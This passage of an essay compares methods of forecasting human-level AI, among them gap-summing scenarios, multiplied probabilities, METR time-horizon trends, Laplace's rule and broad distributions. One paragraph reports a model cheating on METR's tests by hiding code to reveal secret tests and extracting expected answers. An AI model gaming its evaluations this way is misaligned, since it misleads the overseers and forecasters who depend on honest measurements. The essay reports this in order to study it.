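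Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven help from AI to cause "growth spurts". Suppose a training method has two necessary processes that each use half the computing. If AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of ten, the total falls by a factor of about 1.8. Even if that process needed no computing at all, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend on the process AI had not improved. For a few months, researchers might reasonably believe the acceleration was self-sustaining.

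AI is likely to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as whether a program runs faster. It is likely to help less with new architectures, which are harder to test. LeCun expects most of the remaining problems to require new architectures. Cunningham and colleagues account for this difference by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate while progress in broad ones did not, for example because the right data was missing. A laboratory might then improve its training methods ever faster while its robots still could not handle dishes reliably.

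The same speed-up applies to known problems. LeCun's estimate is ten years without an unforeseen obstacle and at least twenty with one. If AI made half of all the work five times faster, those figures would fall to six and twelve, so an unforeseen obstacle would still double the wait. It might more than double it, because researchers can hand over a known problem more easily than one they have yet to describe. If AI made 80 percent of the work on known problems five times faster, but only half of the work on the unforeseen obstacle, the known problems would take 3.6 years and the obstacle six.

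## Forecasts that list the remaining obstacles

Some forecasters list the steps that remain before human-level AI, estimate how long each will take, and add time for obstacles they haven't foreseen. Even a careful list doesn't help them decide how much time to add, because they don't know what those obstacles are.

### Adding up gaps

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI programmers greatly speed up AI research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimated when a company would first build a *superhuman coder*. This is an AI that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, using little enough computing power that the company could run 30 copies for every engineer on 5 percent of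 its computing budget. It is a narrower goal than human-level AI.

They started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which they thought the best human would score about 1.5 after eight hours' work on each. The best model at the time scored about 0.6. They fitted a curve to past scores, which reached 1.5 sometime in 2026, and asked what a model with that score would still be unable to do inside a real company. They listed six gaps, plus a seventh entry for "unknown unknowns". Two forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated the same gaps. The table gives everyone's median estimates in months.

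| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger and more complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

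These are months of progress at the 2024 rate. A simulation draws a size for each gap, adds them up, and shortens the total because AI will increasingly help with the research. For example, if progress averaged twice the 2024 rate, Lifland's 42.5 months would take about 21. The simulation's median dates were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

The leftover gap makes up 13 percent of Lifland's sum, 9 percent of Jurkovic's and 20 percent of FutureSearch's. These shares somewhat understate its importance because its range is lopsided toward longer times. Lifland gave it an 80 percent chance of lying between 1 and 30 months, and a lognormal distribution with that range has an average of about 13 months, more than twice its median. The leftover gap can only add time, so a good surprise can shorten the forecast only by making a gap smaller than expected.

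These numbers have little support. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a median and a range with no reasoning. FutureSearch gave several reasons for its figure, but they are word for word the reasons it gave for its estimate of the feedback gap, which looks like a copying mistake. Schwarz later gave a better reason on FutureSearch's behalf in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*. He named communication between AI agents as the top contender for an unforeseen difficulty, since even a small project requires a team to decide who does what and how to combine the results. That worry is sensible, but now that Schwarz has named it, it is a known open problem that could have its own row, and the leftover gap would need a new justification.

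A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people have poor intuitions about which capabilities a task requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has closed the original ones. This is LeCun's argument applied to a particular model. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal, although people had once made a similar mistake about chess.

The most prominent difficulty so far was on the list. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models can complete very large software projects when the results are easy to check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) finds that they still struggle with complex real-world work, and counts the difference between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. This is more or less the feedback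 gap, the largest entry in FutureSearch's column. Lifland and Jurkovic foresaw it, though they may have underestimated it. The leftover gap is still untested, because no AI has yet crossed all the other gaps.

### What replaced the leftover gap

Fixing mistakes in the model soon moved the forecast by much more than the 5.5 months allowed for unlisted obstacles. In May 2025 Lifland corrected several of them, including how the model handled diminishing returns to research, which delayed his median forecast by 15 months, to March 2030. The group then built a new model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point.

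The new model extends the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches the level needed for an *automated coder*, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. That required level has to include any allowance for difficulties missing from METR's tests. Lifland had already made such an allowance in a simpler model in 2025. He thought a superhuman coder would have to handle real tasks that take people about six months, but he required a time horizon of ten years on METR's tests, partly because the tests leave out difficulties such as poor feedback. That is 20 times as long, or 4.3 doublings, which adds about 19 months at his estimate of 4.5 months per doubling. His 80 percent range for the required time horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years.

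The required level is also easy to change. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his required level from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of this change and evidence that the time horizon was growing faster than expected. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

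In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to predict the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of the second assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The time needed is then

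5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which leads to about May 2028. The time horizon and revenue methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. But the same few people guessed the inputs to all three, and they admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

None of these methods accounts for unknown unknowns, so the forecasters adjust the results by hand. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, though by less than in 2025 because the new model is better tested. His colleague Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 percent, and its nearly 90 percent chance by January 2035 to 80 percent, citing unknown unknowns among other reasons. In another of his reasons, which resembles masking, he suggests that models' poor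 judgment or misaligned goals could become the bottleneck once their technical skill has grown, so a trend measured today would not yet show the slowdown. Kokotajlo's forecast follows the model almost exactly.

Lifland was glad that he had made a similar adjustment in 2025, when the old model gave December 2028 and he chose 2030. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate, but nobody has built a superhuman coder, so he is comparing one forecast with another. The same August update estimated that progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in "AI 2027". At 75 percent, it estimated, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, earlier than either date. A member of the AI Futures Project, asked why his own dates differ from Kokotajlo's, guessed that "vibes" were the biggest difference outside the model.

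### Multiplying probabilities

Another way to use a list is to estimate the chance that each step will happen by a certain date and multiply the chances together. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this, estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10 and 45 percent. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. That work includes physical work, so their list includes robots.

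| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | Open, with fast progress |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | Open |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Met for many coding tasks, open for the rest |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% | Open; useful in some factories, poor at housework |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Open, with heavy investment |
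| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | On course |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | On course |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | On course |
| A pandemic does not derail progress | 90% | On course |
| A depression does not derail progress | 95% | On course |

The product is 0.4 percent, and it is very sensitive to small changes in the probability of every step. Ten steps at 60 percent each give 0.6 percent, ten at 80 percent give 11 percent, and ten at 90 percent give 35 percent. Few people could say confidently whether an uninvented technology has a 60 or an 80 percent chance of appearing within 20 years, yet using 80 instead of 60 for every step raises the result almost eighteenfold.

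Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the usual mistake in such arguments the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People divide an event into many stages, avoid giving any stage a very high probability, and conclude that the event is nearly impossible. His best-known example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50 percent chance of surviving each, and concluded that he had a 2 percent chance of winning. Yudkowsky argues that people forget how much they would learn from success in the early stages, and that they neglect other routes to the same result.

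An example shows how much the first of these errors can matter. Suppose AGI requires ten steps and is equally likely to be easy, with a 95 percent chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 25 percent chance at each. Averaged over the two cases, each step has a 60 percent chance, and multiplying ten of those gives a 0.6 percent chance that all ten succeed. The true chance is about 30 percent, because all ten succeed about 60 percent of the time in the easy case (0.95^10) and almost never in the hard case. One success should raise the estimate for the next step from 60 to about 80 percent, and a second should raise it to about 90.

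Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both complaints. They conceded that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that they had used conditional probabilities, some of which were lower than the unconditional ones. For example, a country that sees a rival about to build AGI may be more likely to start a war, and frightened voters may demand regulation. They also said that their steps were general enough to cover many routes, and used the image of a forest that may hide unseen boulders as well as unseen paths.

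The defence works better for wars and regulation than for the technical steps. The 16 percent for running costs assumes somebody has already invented the algorithms. But researchers can't easily discover an algorithm that needs far more computing than they can afford, because they couldn't test it. An algorithm they have found to work is therefore probably not extremely expensive to run. The forest image is fair but doesn't help to choose a number, because it doesn't show whether there are more paths or more boulders.

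Their list also has no separate entry for unforeseen obstacles. A software problem that nobody has thought of would fall under the first step, so the allowance for it is part of that step's 60 percent. They explain that figure with the words "Hard to say."

None of the ten steps will be settled until 2043, and the record so far is weak evidence about most of them. The chance of avoiding all five possible derailments is 38 percent. If the risk were spread evenly over 20 years, the chance of seeing none of them by late 2026 would still be 84 percent. OpenAI dropped a planned model over safety concerns, which is a small example of a delay caused by AI itself, but it did not stop the field.

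The cost step is the easiest to check against later evidence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain as their best guide, estimating that it performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, but allowed that AGI might need up to 10,000 times more or fewer. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, used a figure of 10¹⁵ and projected that in 20 years a dollar would buy 3 × 10²⁰ operations. At that price, an hour of brain-scale computing would cost about one cent with his figure and at least $1,200 with theirs. Experience with coding favours a figure well below theirs. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated in 2025 that AI was already about 30 times cheaper than people on a typical METR task. Erdil warns that this advantage is smaller on newer and broader tasks, so the 16 percent estimate for this step looks too low, but the cost of doing nearly all human work is still unknown.

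### Counting missing capabilities

In April 2025 Patel interviewed the forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, before co-founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Patel has invested in Mechanize. Besiroglu counted the major capabilities that AI had gained in about ten years: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning, including coding and mathematics. That is roughly one every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in the computing used for training. He then named some that might still be missing, such as staying coherent over long periods, acting autonomously, and understanding images and other inputs as fully as a person does.

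Three missing capabilities at three years each would take nine years, until 2034. But Erdil's date for AI that can do literally everything a remote worker can do was around 2045, and Besiroglu's was about five years earlier. At the old pace, 20 years is enough for six or seven new capabilities, about twice as many as they named. Part of the difference comes from computing, because Besiroglu thought the world economy could support only another three or four tenfold increases in it, enough for one more capability at the old rate. The rest has to come from unlisted capabilities, and neither man said how many he was allowing for.

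Patel objected that the remaining capabilities might take little extra computing, since turning a language model into a chatbot, and later into a reasoning model, had taken only about 1 percent more. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight. Someone who tried to build a reasoning model in 2015 would also have needed far more data, better chips and more efficient models. His reply is a good argument that each capability takes years of supporting work, but much of that work may already be done for the next one.

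Patel also pointed to the steady growth of METR's time horizon, which suggested that models would handle month-long tasks by 2030. Erdil answered that success in a narrow setting is weak evidence of general skill, and that models still seemed very far from playing an arbitrary new video game. Patel offered Claude's attempt at *Pokémon Red* as a counterexample. Erdil replied that Claude could probably have given a person decent advice on getting out of a cave in the game, but it got stuck there for 48 hours when it played.

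Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if a model could download an unfamiliar game, released after its training, and play it to the end. Only 17 months later, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly met this condition. But a commercial game takes many hours and demands much more of a player's eyesight and memory than ARC-AGI-3's small puzzles.

Earlier lists of what AI cannot do have become outdated. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites Frey and Osborne's 2013 prediction that automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency. Systems that learn from data then made much of that planning unnecessary. A missing capability may only be something today's methods do poorly, and a new method could provide several missing capabilities at once.

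Erdil's written case is based on Nvidia's revenue growth and does not depend on counting capabilities. He estimated that remote workers around the world earn about $20 trillion a year, and that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent average rate. But he expected the growth rate to fall by about 30 percent each time revenue doubled. That gave him a median of about 20 years to full automation, with a 30 percent chance of it happening within ten.

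Erdil wrote that any allowance for a slowdown would lead to a wait of several decades, but rough arithmetic suggests otherwise. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. If the growth rate falls by 30 percent with each doubling, all seven take 26 years. If it falls by 20 percent, they take 15 years, and if it falls by 10 percent, about ten. Erdil's date depends heavily on the 30 percent figure, which is a judgment about obstacles to growth that he mostly doesn't list.

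Erdil's median has changed little since then. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, still gives it as 2045, though Ord adds that Erdil's range of dates has moved earlier since 2023. Besiroglu moved his dates later for a time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) lists him as an exception between 2023 and 2025, when most forecasters moved their dates earlier. It also reports that everyone in its sample who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

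### The size of the allowance

These methods fail in different ways, but all of them require an estimate of the delay from unlisted obstacles, and none has a good way to make one. Given the same list of gaps, three sets of forecasters allowed 3, 5.5 and 14.7 months for unlisted obstacles. LeCun would presumably allow much more, since he adds ten years or more for one unforeseen obstacle. However, he is forecasting human-level AI, while they are forecasting a superhuman coder. If Lifland replaced his 5.5 months with ten years and kept every other entry, his total would rise from 42.5 months to 157.

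In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that the field has no resolved forecasts for calibrating such judgments. They also note that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data. A long record of dated lists would help, because researchers could count how often a list had left out an important obstacle and measure how much delay that obstacle had caused.

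Lifland and Jurkovic's table could be an early entry in that record. If AI crosses the six named gaps and still can't replace a company's programmers, the extra time it takes to do so will show how large the seventh gap was. But someone would first have to show that AI had crossed the six, and Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that the benchmarks for this do not exist yet.

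## Forecasts that cover unknown obstacles without listing them

A forecaster who can't estimate how long unlisted obstacles will delay human-level AI may not need to. AI researchers have always run into problems they hadn't foreseen, so the record of past progress already includes the resulting delays. She can extrapolate from that record, or give late dates enough probability to cover unforeseen delays.

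### Extending a measured trend

The best-known record of this kind is METR's time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the method. People with the right expertise do a set of software and reasoning tasks while METR records how long they take, and then AI models attempt the same tasks. Models almost always succeed at the shortest tasks and fail more often as the tasks get longer, so METR can fit a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

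*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* sets how steeply the chance falls. The 50 percent time horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*.

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a 50 percent time horizon of about 16 hours, the figure Marcus discusses in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The writer Ramez Naam gives its 80 percent time horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. These two values fit a curve with *k* = 1. If the curve kept that shape for short tasks, the model would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less.

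A working month is about 167 hours, so a 16-hour time horizon has to double log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 times to reach it. That takes about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, as recent models suggest, and 24 months if it doubles every seven, which METR (2026) gives as the trend from 2019 to 2025. Starting from spring 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in mid-2027 at the faster rate and spring 2028 at the slower one.

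Neither date includes a separate allowance for unforeseen obstacles. If surprises took up a third of researchers' time between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon would have doubled every 4.7 months without them, instead of every seven. A forecaster who uses the seven-month doubling time has therefore already allowed for as many surprises as before, and would count them twice if she added more time.

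The trend accounts only for obstacles of the size and frequency that researchers met during the period METR's record covers. If an obstacle big enough to stop progress for years turns up once every 20 years on average, the chance of a six-year period without one is 74 percent (e^(−6/20)). A smooth six-year trend is therefore weak evidence that such obstacles don't exist. The one LeCun has in mind would add ten years or more, longer than the whole record.

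Some trends in the inputs to AI go back further. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for the computing power a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. They round the product down to 10 and call it the growth in *effective compute*. The trend in computing power per dollar is six decades old, so it has continued through many more surprises than METR's has.

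If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would increase about 10 billion times in a decade. If the true rate were fivefold, it would increase about 10 million times, and at twentyfold about 10 trillion times. Genewein and colleagues warn that with growth this fast, uncertainty increases so quickly that a median forecast may not help with decisions. They also think it is impossible to say definitively how much more capable the extra compute will make AI systems. Any obstacle of the kind LeCun describes would lie in this step from compute to capability.

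### How exact the measurements are

METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using, so the calculation above starts from the last value those tasks could reliably measure. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and the best models had begun to solve nearly every task in the set.

The problem was already serious in February, when METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than the number of doublings between 16 hours and a working month. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR also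 had few long tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, extended the trend in January 2026. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run doubling time implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Opus 4.6 came out weeks later, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The trend probably gave too late a date, but the interval was so wide that nobody could be sure by how much.

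The growth rate is more reliable than the individual values. A LessWrong post from November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would raise or lower the whole trend line without changing its slope, and at the faster rate it would move the date when time horizons reach a working month by about five months.

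ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would change the slope. If METR tends to give harder tasks to better programmers, those programmers finish sooner than typical ones would, so long tasks look shorter than they are. The measured time horizons of the latest models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

Models can also cheat. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret set of tests. In another task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. This is a small case of masking, since a model that couldn't find such tricks wouldn't have caused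 the problem, and it affects a measurement that forecasters use.

### Abilities the trend does not measure

One objection to extending a trend is that it gives no information about abilities the tests don't measure. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of the ways its original tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task, none involves working with or against other agents, and few punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Marcus adds that the graph covers only software development.

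An obstacle that affected only messy work could therefore appear without changing the line. Epoch AI found a similar limit in its study of whether progress has sped up. The three measures that showed acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train models by reinforcement learning.

METR has since begun to fill the gap. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's account. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. They produced no useful new tests for AI when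 asked to design some, in the view of METR's staff, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters had already listed poor feedback and judgment as obstacles, so this one isn't unforeseen, though the original graph could not have revealed it.

Naam thinks the trend is misleading even for AI research. Using data published by OpenAI and Google, he calculates that models reach 80 percent success on real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and about nine minutes long at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also says the gap is growing.

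The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* only partly support Naam. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could handle at these low success rates more than doubled in seven months. That is no slower than METR's long-run trend. But Naam's measure depends on reliability on short tasks, which may be improving much less.

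The same data suggest that a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty in real work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If something other than length causes this difference, longer time horizons won't remove it.

### Rates from a record of failure

Another way to forecast from the past is to use only the number of years in which nobody has built human-level AI. Each year counts as a failure whatever the cause, so the number reflects the effects of obstacles that nobody has identified.

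The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace provided the simplest rule. If something has failed *n* times and one knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next attempt is

1 / (*n* + 2)

The formula comes from treating every possible success rate as equally likely at the start and then adjusting for the failures. AI became a research field in 1956, with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. After 70 years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/72, or 1.4 percent. The chance of ten more failures in a row is

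71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

which leaves about 12 percent for success within ten years.

The rule gives absurdly high odds for the early years. In 1956, with no failures yet, it would have put the chance of success at 50 percent in the first year and 91 percent within ten years, which is more optimistic than even Simon and Newell were.

Tom Davidson refined the method in "Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines", a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He imagined somebody who had lived in isolation since 1956 and learned each year only how much work and computing had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI, which he defined roughly as AI that can do any mental task a person can. To replace Laplace's 50 percent, Davidson looked at other cases, such as how often serious research fields achieve an ambitious goal they have set themselves. He favoured a chance of between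 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for the first year, with 1 in 300 in the middle. If that first chance is *q*, the chance after *n* failures is

1 / (1/*q* + *n*)

If *q* is 1 in 300, then after 70 years without success, the chance of success is 1 in 370 in the next year and 2.6 percent in the next ten. At the ends of his range for *q*, the ten-year chances are 0.9 and 5.6 percent. Laplace's rule is the special case in which *q* is one half.

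Counting each calendar year as one attempt gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2025. Davidson therefore also tried counting each 1 percent increase in the total research done, or in computing, as one attempt. A year in which the total grows by 4 percent contains about four attempts, and a year in which it grows by 15 percent contains about 14. Since AI research has grown quickly, this raises the chances for recent and coming years. After combining several approaches, his central estimate was about an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

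These methods ignore all visible progress. In 1996, after 40 years of failure, Laplace's rule gave a 20 percent chance of success in the next ten years. In 2026 it gives 12 percent, although machines can now write software and hold conversations. Davidson left such progress out because he wanted a starting point that forecasters could adjust with other evidence. Forecasters worried about the first-step fallacy might prefer to leave it out too, since impressive programs have misled people before, but anyone who stopped at his starting point in late 2026 would ignore most of what the field has learned.

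The rule also fits poorly with LeCun's mountain analogy. If researchers have to cross several peaks in turn, the chance of reaching human-level AI in the next year should be close to zero at first and rise as they cross them. But when each calendar year counts as a trial, both Laplace's and Davidson's estimates of that chance can only fall until somebody succeeds.

### Hanson's question

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, looked for a way to use what researchers know about progress without asking them to predict anything. From about 2012, he asked AI experts he met what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past 20 years. He collected only a dozen or so answers. Most were between 5 and 10 percent, and almost none of the researchers had noticed any acceleration.

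If a subfield covered a share *s* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the time remaining is

20 × (1 − *s*)/*s* years

or 180 years for 10 percent and 380 for 5 percent. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably centuries away unless something changed the pace. His question has real advantages. Researchers have seen the past 20 years for themselves, and they know their own subfield better than AI as a whole.

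The researchers don't know the total distance, however, and their estimates of it leave out obstacles they haven't seen. Suppose a researcher has covered 10 units in 20 years and sees 90 more ahead, so she answers 10 percent. If another 100 units are hidden, the true share is 5 percent, and the rest will take 380 years at that pace instead of 180. Her answer may even fall as she advances. If she covers 10 more units over the next 20 years but discovers 100 new ones, she will have covered 10 of 200 units in that time and will answer 5 percent. Hanson's method doesn't require a written list of obstacles, but each answer depends on the obstacles the researcher has in mind.

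Forecasts can also overestimate the distance. In 2012, a language researcher might reasonably have treated grammar, word meanings, general knowledge and conversation as separate problems, each needing decades of work. Training on large amounts of text solved most of each within about ten years. For language, at least, a forecast of centuries was too long by far more than any hidden obstacle LeCun describes would add.

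It is also doubtful whether "10 percent of the distance" means anything. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has nothing like the Celsius scale, where every degree is the same size. Without such a scale, researchers can't tell whether two steps in capability are equal, so they can't add them up into a distance. The objection also applies to trends, because a model whose time horizon doubles isn't necessarily twice as capable.

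A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by defining the goal as a score on the measure being extrapolated. The researchers who extrapolated the ratings of chess programs only had to find when the trend would reach Kasparov's rating. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that no metric exists for progress towards human-level AI, so someone who extrapolates METR's trend still has to guess which time horizon would be enough to indicate human-level AI.

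### Broad distributions

A forecaster can also accept that she doesn't know and spread her probability over many dates. Toby Ord argues for this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

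Ord's interval is very lopsided. His median wait is about 12 years, four times his earliest likely wait of three years, but his latest likely wait is more than eight times the median. A lognormal distribution that matched his earliest likely wait and his median would put the 90th percentile at 48 years, roughly half his figure.

Even forecasters known for early dates have distributions of this shape. Ord reports Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave 28 percent to the current US presidential term, 35 percent to the next, 13 percent to the one after that, and 24 percent to everything later. Ord thinks a sensible policymaker would conclude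 that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive, and that this conclusion would be closer to Kokotajlo's meaning than "four years".

The late tail is long partly because human-level AI can't arrive before today, while nothing limits how late it can be, and partly because it is uncertain whether today's methods will be enough. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that they will be enough and will succeed within 20 years, and a 30 percent chance that AI needs an idea nobody has had, which has a 2 percent chance of turning up each year. In the second case, there is about a 50 percent chance that the wait exceeds 34 years. Overall, there is a 16 percent chance that it exceeds 30 years and a 4 percent chance that it exceeds a century. As years pass without success, the second case becomes more likely, so the expected remaining wait gets longer.

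Ord argues for broad forecasts because experts disagree. Many well-informed people give very different dates, and he thinks none of them has good grounds for assuming that the others see less clearly. That is a good reason to include both Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates, but it is a weaker defence against unforeseen obstacles, because combining forecasts may miss what all the experts have overlooked. The combined forecast then depends on how much probability each expert gave to very late dates, which is again a judgment.

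Ord wants governments and researchers to hedge against transformative AI arriving early, when the world would be least prepared, rather than choose a convenient date from the credible range or wait until the uncertainty goes away. But he gives it only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book or a new organization that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He suspects that people who work on AI risk neglect such projects. A late arrival would probably happen under different governments and perhaps with different leading companies, so plans designed around today's may be useless by then.

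The 80 percent figure is rough because it assumes that a project is worthless if AI arrives first and keeps its full value otherwise. Ord adds that work done now may be worth more because fewer people are doing it. His advice depends more on early and late dates both having a substantial chance than on the exact shape of the distribution, so it would still hold if his numbers were fairly far off.

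### If an obstacle appeared tomorrow

Suppose several laboratories find tomorrow that their models' judgment deteriorates after a few days of continuous work. Nobody expected this or understands it, and fixing it will take ten years. The table shows how each forecast would change if nobody adjusted it by hand.

| Method | In the first week | After three years without progress |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon trend | No change | Average doubling time rises from 4 to 8 months, if the tests include long enough tasks |
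| Growth in effective compute | No change | No change, unless investors lose patience |
| Laplace's rule | No change | Chance for the next ten years falls from 12.3 to 11.9 percent |
| Hanson's question | Share covered falls as soon as researchers see a longer distance ahead | Share stays low |
| Ord's distribution | No change | Median moves from 2038 to about 2041 |

The first row is based on the assumption that the time horizon doubled nine times in the three years before the obstacle and then stopped growing. A line fitted to all six years would still predict steady growth. A forecaster who used that line would expect the horizon to reach a working month in another 27 months, although seven years of the delay remained. The last row changes Ord's distribution only by removing the dates that have passed, with an assumed lognormal shape for its later half. In practice, Ord would presumably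 read about the obstacle and revise his forecast by more than this.

Only forecasts based on Hanson's question would change as soon as the obstacle appeared, because they rely on people who would notice it. Those people would react just as quickly to false obstacles. In mid-2024 a researcher could have concluded from GPT-4o's low score on the first ARC-AGI puzzles that abstract reasoning was much further away than she had thought, and lengthened her forecast a few months before o3 solved most of them. Forecasts made with the slower methods would rightly have stayed the same.

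Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect sudden breaks in trends as well as extend them. They suggest following several indicators at once and deciding beforehand which results, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, should cause a reassessment. A forecaster could also set triggers for slow progress. For example, if she expects the time horizon to double three times in a year, she could decide to reconsider her trend if it doesn't double even once.

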